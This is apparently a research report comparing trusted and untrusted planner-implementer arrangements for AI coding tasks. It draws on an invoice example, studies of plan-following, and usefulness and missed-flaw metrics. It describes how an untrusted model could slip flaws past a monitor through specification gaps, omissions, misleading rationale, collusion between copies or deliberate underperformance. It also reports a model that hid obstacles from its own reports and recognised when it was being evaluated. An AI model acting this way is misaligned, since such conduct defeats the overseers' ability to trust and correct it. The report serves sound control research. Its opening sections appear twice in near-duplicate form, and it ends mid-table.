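# Should the trusted or the untrusted model split a coding task?

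## The two arrangements and the terms used to compare them

Two AI models can share a programming task by having one divide it into parts and write instructions for each, while the other writes the code. The choice of planner usually depends only on how well each model plans, but it is harder when one model is strong but has not been shown to have good intentions, and the other is weaker but safe to rely on. The weaker model may plan so poorly that some work never gets finished. If the stronger model plans instead, a model with uncertain intentions decides what each part of the program is for.

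The question belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety that looks for ways to get useful work out of a model without assuming the model has good intentions. But much of the relevant evidence comes from research on code planning, code review, and the mathematics of proving programs correct.

### Why a developer would use a model it does not trust

The weak model often can't do the job. A developer who used only models with proven intentions would give up a good deal of capability, and capability and good conduct don't always improve together.

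OpenAI ran into this in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's story, said the model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor. At times it failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, and it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's longer account, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, said the model was also better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. In the same article, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up as soon as it meets an obstacle.

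Holding a model back is one response, but the pressure to use strong models remains. In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released, to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. The second finding weakens the other test evidence, because a model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. OpenAI responded partly by monitoring its models more closely. Before it expanded its internal use of the model for programming, it built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop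 them (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026).

None of this is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has harmful goals. A model that leaves an obstacle out of a report may just be sloppy. But a company can want a model's work and have no good reason to rely on its honesty well before anyone catches the model doing something terrible.

### Where the idea of splitting work for oversight comes from

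The non-profit Ought developed the best-known version of the idea in a project on what it called factored cognition, which means solving hard problems by combining small pieces of work from people who don't know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question, but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and can call on 100 more. The question is how much such a tree of workers could solve. In a talk in May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described how to build one with real people. Each worker gets a question and a scratchpad, and can answer directly or pose subquestions, which go to different people. A worker sees only the question and any answers that come back. This is attractive for safety because the reasoning is visible. A bad result would have to come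 from a series of steps that people had endorsed, which Stuhlmüller thought was a better starting point than an opaque system, though far from a guarantee. Ought also tried the idea on programming puzzles in an experiment called Relay Programming, which Buck Shlegeris had proposed. To illustrate the game on his personal blog, Shlegeris (2017) picked a puzzle that he was 75% confident of solving in five hours, but expected to make almost no progress on in ten minutes.

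A year later Shlegeris co-wrote *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which turned the same idea into a way of training models. A person divides a question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, gets a little better, and the cycle repeats. They tested this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied many times, and the rule for dividing the problem was that 2*k* shuffles are *k* shuffles followed by *k* more. The method worked almost as well as training on correct answers, and needed tens of thousands of example divisions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a fixed algorithm stood in for the person, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't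 show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. Their more lasting contribution may be the observation that, because nobody in this scheme has an outside measure of a good answer, the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". They add that a very sophisticated model might even take over the job of finding useful subquestions.

Together, those two remarks raise a problem. If the goal depends on how the task is divided, then whichever model divides the task has a large influence over the goal.

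The early work did not need to address this because it assumed that the workers were willing. Ought imagines assistants who are as motivated as the person they help. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage over human teams in using copies of a model, which have no politics or conflicting preferences because each is trained only to solve the problem it gets. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, lists well-motivated workers as a simplifying condition. Control researchers are concerned with the case where one of the workers cannot be assumed to be well motivated.

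### The roles, and what "trusted" means

The *decomposer* is the model that divides a task into subtasks and writes the instructions for each. The instructions for a subtask are its *subtask specification*, and they cover what that part may assume and what it must deliver. The *implementer* is the model that writes the code for a subtask. The *monitor* is the trusted model or person that reviews instructions or code for faults. One model can hold two of these roles, and a trusted model often would, because a developer may have only one trusted model.

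A *trusted model* is one that its users judge very unlikely to cause harm on purpose, usually because it is too weak to do so unnoticed. An *untrusted model* is a stronger model that nobody has shown to be well-intentioned. In the *trusted split*, the trusted model decomposes the task and the untrusted model implements it. The *untrusted split* reverses these roles.

"Weak" and "trusted" mean different things, but they are easy to confuse because in practice the same model is usually both. A weak model has limited capabilities, while a trusted model is one believed not to cause harm on purpose. A small model from an unknown source is weak but untrusted, since somebody may have trained it to insert a backdoor on cue. A strong model could become trusted if someone found a convincing way to establish its intentions, which is hard because the model may recognise the test. In most companies, an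 experienced human engineer is both strong and trusted.

When a model is trusted because it is too weak to do harm unnoticed, that trust also depends on the people and tools that would notice the harm. If a company started to review the model's code less before running it, the model could lose its trusted status without changing.

Trust concerns only a model's motives, so a trusted model can still be confidently wrong. Some evidence for this comes from people in the same position, in a set-up for testing oversight methods called sandwiching. An AI system sits between non-experts, who know less about a task than it does, and experts, who know more. The non-experts try to get good work out of the system, and the experts check how well they did. The non-experts play the part of the trusted, weak model, overseeing a capable system that may not use its ability when asked. *AGISF Week 4* summarises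 a 2022 experiment in which the non-experts broadly succeeded but were highly confident in some false answers. Nobody in the experiment acted in bad faith, as far as the summary shows. A weak model acting as a monitor could make the same kind of honest mistake and approve a bad plan.

It was unclear from the start how much skill the decomposer needs. Christiano and colleagues thought that dividing a task is strictly easier than solving it without help, which would suit a weak decomposer. Stuhlmüller, discussing how to break the understanding of a sentence into tiny steps, said that dividing the task correctly is substantially harder than doing it. I don't think these claims contradict each other.

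## The two arrangements and the terms used to compare them

Two AI models can share a coding task by having one divide it into parts and write instructions for each, while the other writes the code. This report considers a pair in which the untrusted model is stronger, but nobody has established that it won't deliberately cause harm, and the trusted model is weaker but safe to rely on. Either can do the planning. If the trusted model does it, some work may never get finished because the plans are poor, whereas giving the job to the untrusted model lets it decide what each part of the program is for.

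The question belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety that looks for ways to get useful work out of a model without assuming it has good intentions. But much of the relevant evidence comes from code planning, code review, and the mathematics of proving programs correct.

### Why a developer would use a model it does not trust

The weak model often can't do the job. A developer who used only models proven trustworthy would give up a good deal of capability. Capability and good behavior don't always improve together.

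OpenAI ran into this in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's story, said the model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, and it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. But it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In that article, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from turning lazy when it meets an obstacle.

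Holding a model back is one response, but the pressure to use strong models remains. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests, which found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test, so this awareness makes the other test results less reliable. As part of its response, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, before it widened its internal use of the model for programming, according to Infobae's *OpenAI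 lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

None of this is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra wants to harm anyone. A model that leaves an obstacle out of a report may just be sloppy. But a company can want a model's work and have no good grounds to rely on its honesty, even if nobody has caught the model doing something terrible.

### Where the idea of splitting work for oversight comes from

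The non-profit Ought gave the idea its best-known form in a project on what it called factored cognition, which meant solving hard problems by combining small pieces of work from people who don't know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment about how much a tree of workers could solve. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, but you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each and can each call on 100 more. In a talk in May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described how to build such a tree with real people. Each worker gets a question and a scratchpad, and can answer directly or pose subquestions, which go to different people. Workers see only their own question and the answers to their subquestions. This is attractive for safety because the reasoning happens in the open. A bad result would have to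 come out of a series of steps that people had endorsed, which Stuhlmüller thought a much better starting point than the usual kind of training, though far from a guarantee. Ought also tried the idea on programming puzzles, in an experiment called Relay Programming that Buck Shlegeris had proposed. To illustrate it, Shlegeris (2017), on his personal blog, picked a puzzle on which he expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but which he was 75% confident of solving in five hours.

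A year later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the same idea into a way of training models in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person divides a question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, gets a little better, and the cycle repeats. They tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle, and the rule for dividing the problem was that 2*k* shuffles are *k* shuffles followed by *k* more. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example divisions, where ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a fixed algorithm stood in for the person, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether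 people can divide interesting real tasks. The paper's more lasting contribution may be its observation that, because nobody in this scheme has an outside measure of a good answer, the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". They add, in a parenthesis, that a very sophisticated model might even take over finding useful subquestions.

Together, those two remarks imply a problem. If the goal enters through how the task is divided, whichever model divides it has a lot of influence over the goal.

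### The roles, and what "trusted" means

The early work could ignore that problem because it assumed willing workers. Ought imagines assistants who are as motivated as the person they help. Christiano and colleagues count the lack of politics and conflicting preferences among copies of a model as an advantage over human teams, since each copy is trained only to solve the problem it gets. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, lists well-motivated workers among its simplifying assumptions. Comparing the two arrangements carefully requires dropping this assumption for one of the models and defining a few terms.

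The *decomposer* is the model that divides a task into subtasks and writes a *subtask specification* for each, stating what that part may assume and what it must deliver. The *implementer* is the model that writes the code for a subtask. The *monitor* is the trusted model or person that reviews specifications or code for faults. One model can hold two of these roles, and a trusted model often would, because a developer may have only one trusted model available.

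A *trusted model* is one that its users judge very unlikely to cause harm on purpose, usually because it is too weak to do so unnoticed. An *untrusted model* is a stronger model whose good intentions nobody has established. Each arrangement is named after the model that decomposes the task. In the *trusted split*, the trusted model decomposes the task and the untrusted model implements it, while the *untrusted split* reverses these roles.

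"Weak" refers to what a model can do, and "trusted" to what it would do on purpose. The terms are easy to confuse because in practice the same model is usually both. A small model from an unknown source is weak but untrusted, since somebody may have trained it to insert a backdoor on cue. A strong model could become trusted if someone could convincingly establish its intentions, which is hard when the model may recognise the test. In most companies, an experienced human engineer is both strong and trusted.

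When a model is trusted because it is too weak to do harm unnoticed, that trust also depends on the people and tools that would notice the harm. If a company started to run the code it writes with less review, the model could lose its trusted status without changing.

"Trusted" describes only a model's motives, so a trusted model can still be confidently wrong. Some evidence comes from people in a similar position, the non-experts in sandwiching experiments. These experiments test oversight methods using an AI system that knows more about a task than the non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the system, and the experts check how well they did. *AGISF Week 4* summarises a 2022 experiment in which the non-experts broadly succeeded but were also highly confident in false answers, though they had no wish to deceive anyone. A weak model acting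 as monitor could likewise approve a bad plan with confidence and no intent to deceive.

How much skill the decomposer needs was unclear from the start. Christiano and colleagues thought that dividing a task is strictly easier than solving it without help, which would suit a weak decomposer. Stuhlmüller, in his talk for Ought, expected that breaking the understanding of a sentence into very many tiny steps would be substantially harder than understanding the sentence. The two claims may not conflict, because thinking of a helpful subquestion for a capable assistant to answer is different from cutting a task so finely that no worker needs the original skill. Programming falls somewhere between these cases, depending on how large the parts are.

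### One task under both arrangements

Suppose a company keeps its invoices in a file, one row per invoice, and someone in accounts asks for a program that turns the list into payments to suppliers. The decomposer, whichever model it is, settles on four parts:

1. Read the rows of the file into records, each with a supplier, an amount and a status.
2. Drop the cancelled invoices.
3. Add up the amounts for each supplier.
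4. Write the payment file that goes to the bank, with one line per supplier.

The specification for the adding-up part might define its input as a list of records, each with a supplier and an amount, with no cancelled invoices among them, and its output as one total per supplier. Another part must therefore remove the cancelled invoices first, because the adding-up part doesn't check for them. A few lines of ordinary code run the four parts in order and pass each result to the next. The decomposer's plan includes both this order and the specifications.

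In the trusted split, the trusted model sees everything: the request from accounts, a sample of the invoice file, and the format the bank requires. It writes the four specifications. Nobody has to check these for malice, though checking them for mistakes would be sensible.

The untrusted model then receives the specifications one at a time, in separate sessions. In the strict form that follows Ought's design, the copy that writes the adding-up part sees only that part's specification, not the request, the other three specifications or any of the other code. It will probably still infer from the words "supplier" and "amount" that money is involved, because the specification must include the information the part needs to work. When the code comes back, the monitor compares it with its specification and checks that it does what the specification requires and nothing else. The monitor does this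 four times, and can do each review without reading the request.

In the untrusted split, the untrusted model must see the whole request in order to divide it. It writes the four specifications and sets the order. Before any code is written, the monitor reads all four specifications together, alongside the request. It checks whether a program built to them would pay the right suppliers the right amounts, which is a different task from checking one function against one paragraph.

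If the monitor approves, the trusted model writes the code, part by part. Nobody expects it to plant a fault, so its code needs only ordinary tests. It might notice an odd instruction, but a model that sees only one specification has little to compare it with. The developer could show it the whole request and invite objections, in which case it would also act as a second monitor.

In real projects, a part of a large program usually has to call existing code, and the implementer has to read some of that code. Ought had the same problem with questions about books, which are too long to paste into a question. It let workers pass pointers to large objects that others could open when needed, but every pointer lets a worker see more. Stuhlmüller noted that short, narrow messages reduce a class of possible security vulnerabilities in the long term, but expected workers to need somewhat more than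 the barest messages to get anything done. A developer who sets up a trusted split has to make the same compromise when deciding how much of the codebase the untrusted implementer may read.

### What makes the whole program right

The finished program is correct if each part meets its specification and the specifications together imply what the user asked for.

The four specifications imply the request only if any four pieces of code that meet them, whoever writes the code and however it works inside, must combine into a program that pays what the company owes. If some code could meet every specification and still pay the wrong amounts, the specifications don't imply the request, even if the code someone actually wrote happens to pay the right amounts. A *boundary flaw* is a fault of this kind, which lies in how the specifications fit together and is present even if every part meets its own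 specification.

An untrusted implementer writes the code, so it can write parts that don't meet their specifications. An untrusted decomposer writes none of the code but chooses what it has to do, so the code can meet every specification and still not fulfill the request.

That is where deliberate harm would enter, but honest mistakes can enter at any step, and the trusted model will make some because it is weak. A trusted decomposer may accidentally write specifications that leave a gap between two parts. An untrusted implementer could then exploit the gap with code that fully meets its specification but still does damage. A trusted split therefore makes it unlikely that anyone left a gap in the specifications on purpose, but it doesn't make them safe.

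The phrase "what the user asked for" is also imprecise, because the person in accounts typed only a sentence or two. In both arrangements, the decomposer makes most of the decisions that the request left open. This is the point about implicit goals in Christiano and colleagues, applied here to a task that produces a payment file. A monitor that checks specifications against a vague request will find many that are compatible with it, and the user might reject some of them on sight.

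### Measuring the two arrangements

We can compare the two arrangements by their usefulness and their missed-flaw rate. *Usefulness* is the share of tasks that the whole arrangement, including the monitor, completes correctly, so it falls if the monitor rejects sound code and the task goes unfinished. The *missed-flaw rate* is the share of tasks that ship with a harmful flaw the monitor did not catch.

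In an invented example, a company runs 200 tasks through one of the arrangements. In 130 of them, the program is correct and goes into use. In 6, the program goes into use with a harmful flaw that the monitor let through. In the other 64, either the monitor stopped the task or the program plainly didn't work. Usefulness is 65% and the missed-flaw rate is 3%. The two rates don't have to add up to a fixed total, and a developer needs both, because an arrangement that never ships a program has a missed-flaw rate of zero but also a usefulness of zero.

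The missed-flaw rate is a share of all tasks, not just those with a flaw, so by itself it is a poor guide to how well the monitor performs. In the invented example, the monitor may have missed 6 flaws out of 60, or 6 out of 6. The rate also does not reflect motive. A payment to the wrong supplier counts the same whether a weak model caused it by mistake or a strong model arranged it.

The rate depends heavily on how the untrusted model behaved during the test. If that model behaved well throughout, the rate may be close to zero even if the monitor would have caught nothing. To learn anything about deliberate harm, researchers have to measure the rate with a model that is trying to get a flaw past the monitor, for instance because they instructed it to.

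## The case for each arrangement

A developer who had measured both rates for both arrangements on its own kind of task could compare the numbers and choose. Most developers won't have those numbers, so they have to rely on arguments about where strength and trust matter most, and on experiments run mostly for other purposes.

### The case for the trusted split

The request for a payment program doesn't cover disputed invoices or suppliers who appear under two spellings. The decomposer has to decide how to handle both, and an untrusted one can choose the answers that suit it without contradicting the request. An implementer has less freedom, because its code either meets its subtask specification or doesn't. So a developer with only one trusted model should use it to divide the task, because there is no clear standard for checking the division.

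The trusted split also makes it hard for copies of the untrusted model to work together. Some harmful programs need their parts to cooperate. For instance, the part that reads the invoice file might let an odd record through, and the part that writes the bank's file might treat that record as an instruction to pay a different account. Neither part would look harmful by itself. But if the implementers work in isolation, as in Ought's design, the copy writing one part can't tell what the copy writing the other will do.

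Isolation protects less well against copies of one model than against different models, because each copy can often guess correctly what the others would do. Still, any scheme the copies could settle on without communicating would have to be generic, since none of them knows what the whole program is for or what the other parts are. A flaw that fits inside one part needs no cooperation, so the monitor still has to read every part.

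Systems built for performance tend to share context more freely than this. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a small model to plan for much larger ones. For each step, the small model writes an instruction, picks a worker, and lists which earlier steps that worker may see. A developer could use such a list to isolate workers, but in this system the first worker always gets the user's whole question. Its results therefore don't show that isolated implementers would do as well.

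In the trusted split, the monitor has a well-defined job because it checks each piece of code against a specification that wasn't written to mislead it. The trusted side can also write tests for a piece before the code exists. If the monitor rejects a piece, the developer can keep the rest of the program and either ask for that piece again or have the trusted model write it. Short pieces may also help a weak reviewer, but experiments on code review would have to confirm this.

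### When the hard part stays whole

All of this assumes that the trusted decomposer can cut the task into parts that are much easier to review than the whole, but difficulty isn't spread evenly through a program. Suppose the accounts department also wants each invoice matched to a delivery note, and warehouse staff typed the notes by hand, with misspelled names and partial quantities. A weak decomposer may write "match invoices to delivery notes" as a single part because it can't break the matching down further. The plan then has five parts of similar length, but nearly all of the difficulty is in the matching, which goes to the untrusted model undivided.

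In one example that Nielsen and colleagues use to illustrate their system, the problem is to count the stretches of an array that contain as many distinct values as the whole array. The planner tells one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python. The first instruction is more or less the original problem, so a reviewer who couldn't check a solution to the problem couldn't check this part either. But the puzzle is short, with little to divide, and the training rewarded correct answers rather than parts that someone could review.

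A model that doesn't understand a part can't specify exactly what it must do, so the implementer has to interpret the specification. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, found that this often goes wrong even without malice. They took three systems in which one agent plans and another writes code, reworded programming problems that the systems had solved, and collected the rewordings on which a system failed in all ten attempts. They attribute 75.3% of the failures to a gap between planner and coder. The plans were often logically sound but short on detail, and the coders misread them, for instance by overlooking an edge case or getting a condition wrong. An untrusted implementer with a vague specification may misinterpret it deliberately. It then decides what that part of the program should do, which the trusted split was supposed to prevent.

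Defenders of the trusted split can reply that a weak model can learn to divide work. After training on 960 problems, the small planner of Nielsen and colleagues did better on average than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, much larger models from 2025, did in the same role. *Weak-for-Strong* (2025) describes a related method in which a weak model writes a workflow as Python code, a strong model runs it on validation examples, and the weak model revises the workflow based on the accuracy and the errors.

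I would be careful with these results, because they don't fully support the case for a trusted split. GPT-5 and Gemini had no training for the planner's role, and before its own training the small model was worse at it than they were. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that gave every worker the same instruction, to solve the user's question. It scored about 59% on a set of competition programming problems, against 64% for the full version, so much of the skill seems to be in choosing the right models and the order in which they work. Both methods reward correct answers, and a developer would have to add a reward for parts that the trusted model can review. To get more context, a strong untrusted worker could deliberately do well only on instructions that gave it the whole problem, and the planner would learn to write instructions like that.

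If the monitor can't follow a part, the developer can also accept lower usefulness and have the trusted decomposer withhold that part or send it to a human engineer. This doesn't raise the missed-flaw rate as long as the trusted model recognises when a part is too hard for it. It may not always do so, since the non-experts in the sandwiching experiment were highly confident in some false answers.

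### The case for the untrusted split

A strong model may help most as a planner. A wrong decision in the plan spoils every part that depends on it, while a fairly weak model can often write one function from a clear specification. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, a weak planner limited the whole system's performance, and stronger executors couldn't make up for it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that much smaller coders with a strong planner could sometimes match the strong model doing both jobs, although the coders saw the full problem as well as the plan. If this holds generally, having the trusted model split the task puts the weak model in the job where its weakness does the most harm.

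In the untrusted split, a trusted model writes every line that runs. Many ways of hiding harm in software rely on code that doesn't do what it appears to do, such as a comparison that fails for one rare value or a library call with a little-known side effect. An untrusted model that doesn't write the code can't use these tricks directly, and the trusted model won't use them deliberately.

This protection depends on how detailed the specifications are. If the untrusted model can specify the constants, the data structures and the order of every operation, it has in effect written the code. Wang and colleagues' planning prompt forbids Python, pseudocode and line-by-line translation of an imagined implementation. They wanted plans that describe a solution without writing it, but a developer could adopt the same restrictions for safety and have the monitor reject any specification that breaks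 them. Their planner still had to describe data structures and important operations, and a cautious developer might restrict those too.

When the untrusted model writes only the specifications, it can act only through text that a person can read. The four specifications for the payment program fit on a page, and none of that text is executed. Any harm has to come from a written instruction or from an omission, such as failing to assign the check for duplicate invoices to any part. Omissions are hard to spot because the monitor has to think of what is missing, but it can use the original request to work through what a correct payment depends on. The monitor should also examine the reasons a specification gives, because the trusted model receives the specification as a prompt and the untrusted model could use it to mislead the trusted one, for instance by falsely explaining why a check is unnecessary.

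### A good implementer with a bad plan

Having a trusted model write all the code adds little safety if it implements whatever the untrusted model's plan calls for. The trusted model may go ahead even when it has reason to object.

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five coding models 538 Python problems, each with a faulty program and a set of tests. For each problem, people had written a correct diagnosis of the bug and a confident, plausible diagnosis that pointed to the wrong place. The three open models did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none. Yet when asked only to judge whether the wrong diagnosis identified the real cause, all five models mostly answered that it didn't. In another experiment, a model received a new wrong instruction on each of up to five passes, along with a failing test, and it did not become less likely to follow the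 instructions as the failures mounted. That experiment used only problems on which the model had already made the code worse, so it doesn't measure how common such persistence is. Another limitation is that the models did little or no extended reasoning.

An implementer may also fail to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three models and four collections of tasks: household chores in a text simulation, two sets of tasks on websites, and 500 real software issues. In one condition, the model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan out, and then worked in an ordinary loop of thinking, acting and looking at the result, with the plan in view. A program counted the plan as followed if every step it could check had a matching action in the right order, even if the model took other actions in between.

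On three of the four collections, Oota and colleagues report that the models kept only 22% to 45% of their plans, though their detailed results include a figure of 12% for one model on the software issues. The models kept longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept about 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on 71, and the checking program agreed with each person about as well as they did with each other.

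This kind of drift is a problem for the untrusted split even if the implementer isn't malicious, because the finished program may not follow the plan the monitor approved. A developer also can't count on drift to correct a bad plan. Oota and colleagues linked drift to the length and structure of plans, but didn't test whether models depart more often from bad ones.

Some departures from a plan do help. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on real software issues, under different versions of a standard plan. One version told the agent to fix the bug first and then write a test that reproduces it. Devstral-small, a small coding model, still reproduced the bug first. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the workflow the model learned in training. Training gives a model no such workflow to follow when a plan is wrong about which invoices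 a company owes. They also found that leaving out one of the standard steps led to worse results than giving no plan, though part of the drop came from one model that began to produce malformed commands.

The payment program avoids drift between parts because ordinary code runs the four parts in the decomposer's order and the implementer can't skip one. In another condition of the study by Oota and colleagues, a program similarly enforced the plan's structure. With enforcement and the most successful type of plan, one model's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software issues. Part of the household gain came from extra attempts, since that type of plan involved trying about three candidates per task and keeping the one that looked best. A type that involved trying only one plan still reached 84% on the household tasks.

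Enforcing the structure does not improve the plan, though. With enforcement, the same model's success on the household tasks ranged from 56% to 92% depending on the type of plan, and Oota and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models matched the type to the individual task. They also had a separate model score the household plans from 0 to 3. It was given only the goal, the available tools and the plan, which is roughly what a monitor would have in an untrusted split. The scores correlated only weakly with task success, at most 0.18. Most of the average scores lay between 2.4 and 2.9, a narrow range that weakens any correlation, and the scorer was rating the plans' quality, not checking for planted flaws. Even so, a monitor that approves plans because they read well would probably approve many that fail.

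The same model wrote and executed each plan in this study, so the results don't show how closely a trusted implementer would follow a stronger model's plan. A weaker model might drift from the plan more, because it would understand the plan less well than the model that wrote it.

Defenders of the untrusted split can reply that the developer should separate judging the specifications from implementing them. The models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested were much better at recognising a wrong instruction than at resisting it, so the developer shouldn't rely on the implementer to object. Instead, the developer should let the work go ahead only if the monitor approves the specifications. The developer can use tests the same way. In the experiment with repeated instructions, the model could ignore a failing test because the result was only more text, but a rule that no code ships until it passes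 the tests would have stopped those programs.

How well this reply works depends on the flaw. Each diagnosis concerned one program that the judging model could see. It is harder to notice that four specifications, each reasonable alone, would together result in a supplier being overpaid. The judging task, as Jaiswal and colleagues describe it, also contained only wrong diagnoses. A model that called everything wrong would have scored perfectly, so it is unclear how often such a monitor would reject sound instructions.

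### Two arrangements in between

A developer can also have the untrusted model draft the split and the trusted model edit it. Both models receive the request. The trusted model can rewrite, merge or delete the draft specifications and add missing ones, and only the edited version goes to the implementer. The trusted model then only has to understand a proposed way to break up the matching of invoices and delivery notes, which is usually easier than working one out itself.

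When a trusted model edits a split drafted by a stronger, untrusted model, it may edit only what it understands. A paragraph it can't follow will probably stay in, and will then have a trusted model's approval although an untrusted model wrote it. If the trusted model changes nothing, the result is an untrusted split with one round of monitoring. The developer could require the trusted model to restate every part in its own words and cut whatever it can't explain, but this might remove the parts that made the stronger model's draft useful.

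Which model writes the code afterwards also matters. If the untrusted model does, it can leave a gap in the draft and exploit that gap in the code. Isolation also helps less, because the copy that wrote the draft could pass hints to the other copies through its wording. Restating the draft would remove many of those hints. If the trusted model writes the code, the arrangement is close to an untrusted split with a more active monitor.

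Lyu and colleagues tested something similar by placing an extra agent between planner and coder, which explains the plan to the coder in more detail and then checks the code against that explanation. Combined with a step that gives the system several wordings of the same problem, the agent repaired between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures they had found. An intermediary can evidently supply some of the detail a plan lacks. But their agent was meant to clarify the plan, and a trusted editor also has to consider that the plan may be deliberately wrong.

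Alternatively, the untrusted model could split the task while the trusted side writes tests for the whole program. For the payment program, someone could make up a file of twenty invoices, with some cancelled and a few repeated, work out by hand what each supplier should receive, and run the finished program on the file. The tests are based on the request, so their author doesn't need to understand the plan. They help catch boundary flaws, because a tester can see that a total is wrong without knowing which specifications failed to fit together. The trusted side should write the tests before it sees the split, so that the plan doesn't influence what it checks. It should also hide them from the untrusted model, which could otherwise plan around them.

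Tests like these cover only the cases their author thinks of. A flaw that affects one supplier in the last week of December could easily get past a test with twenty invoices. For many programs, nobody knows the right output in advance.

A weak model may also write wrong tests. Liu and colleagues looked at issues that their agents solved only when they had no plan. The standard plan had led the agents to write a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and they kept changing the code without ever passing it. This affected only 4 to 16 of the 497 tasks for each model, after allowing for chance, and the agents may have solved some of them from memory of their training data. In an untrusted split, a wrong test could lower usefulness by blocking a good plan. Worse, it could lead the implementer to change correct code until it gives the wrong answer.

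### Where the cases part

People can agree on most of this and still prefer different arrangements, because they expect different answers to four questions:

1. How much work does a developer lose when the weaker model plans? If training brings the loss close to zero, the untrusted split loses much of its appeal, though it still keeps the untrusted model from writing code.
2. Does a weak reviewer catch more flaws when code arrives in small parts, each with its own specification? If not, the trusted split still gives the developer a plan written in good faith, but the untrusted code is about as hard to check as it was before.
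3. How often is a program wrong although every part meets its specification? The more often this happens by accident, the less a developer gains from having a trusted model write the plan.
4. Can a weaker party check a split that a stronger model made? If it can, the untrusted split offers strong planning at little extra risk. If it can't, the monitor's approval means little, and the developer has to rely on tests of the finished program.

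## How much work is lost when the weaker model plans

When a weaker model plans for a stronger one, they may solve fewer tasks than the stronger model would alone, either because the plan is worse than the stronger model's own would have been or because splitting a task hurts performance whichever model does it. In the best available comparison, on contest problems, the stronger model solved six or seven fewer tasks in a hundred with a weaker model's plan than it did working alone. The effect of splitting itself ranges from a heavy loss to a clear gain, and much of the difference seems to depend on where the task is split.

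### Weaker plans for stronger coders

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring the first loss directly, because they varied the planner and the coder independently. They used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, which are puzzles that require a complete Python program, and 217 from Code2Bench, which require a single function under stated constraints. Each planner wrote three plans per problem. They gave all three, regardless of quality, to every coder paired with that planner and averaged the results. A score is the percentage of problems on which the coder's single attempt passed the tests. They switched off the optional thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

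Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 58.29 on LiveCodeBench when it wrote code without a plan. Its score fell to 50.86 with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, an older and weaker model of the same size, and rose to 71.05 with plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 66.86 with its own plans and 60.00 with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large but weaker open model.

For a few pairs, the results give a rough idea of both arrangements, if we suppose that the weaker model is the trusted one. These are LiveCodeBench scores:

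| Weaker model / stronger model | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Weaker plans, stronger codes | Stronger plans, weaker codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro / GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.71 | 65.71 | 60.00 | 72.19 |
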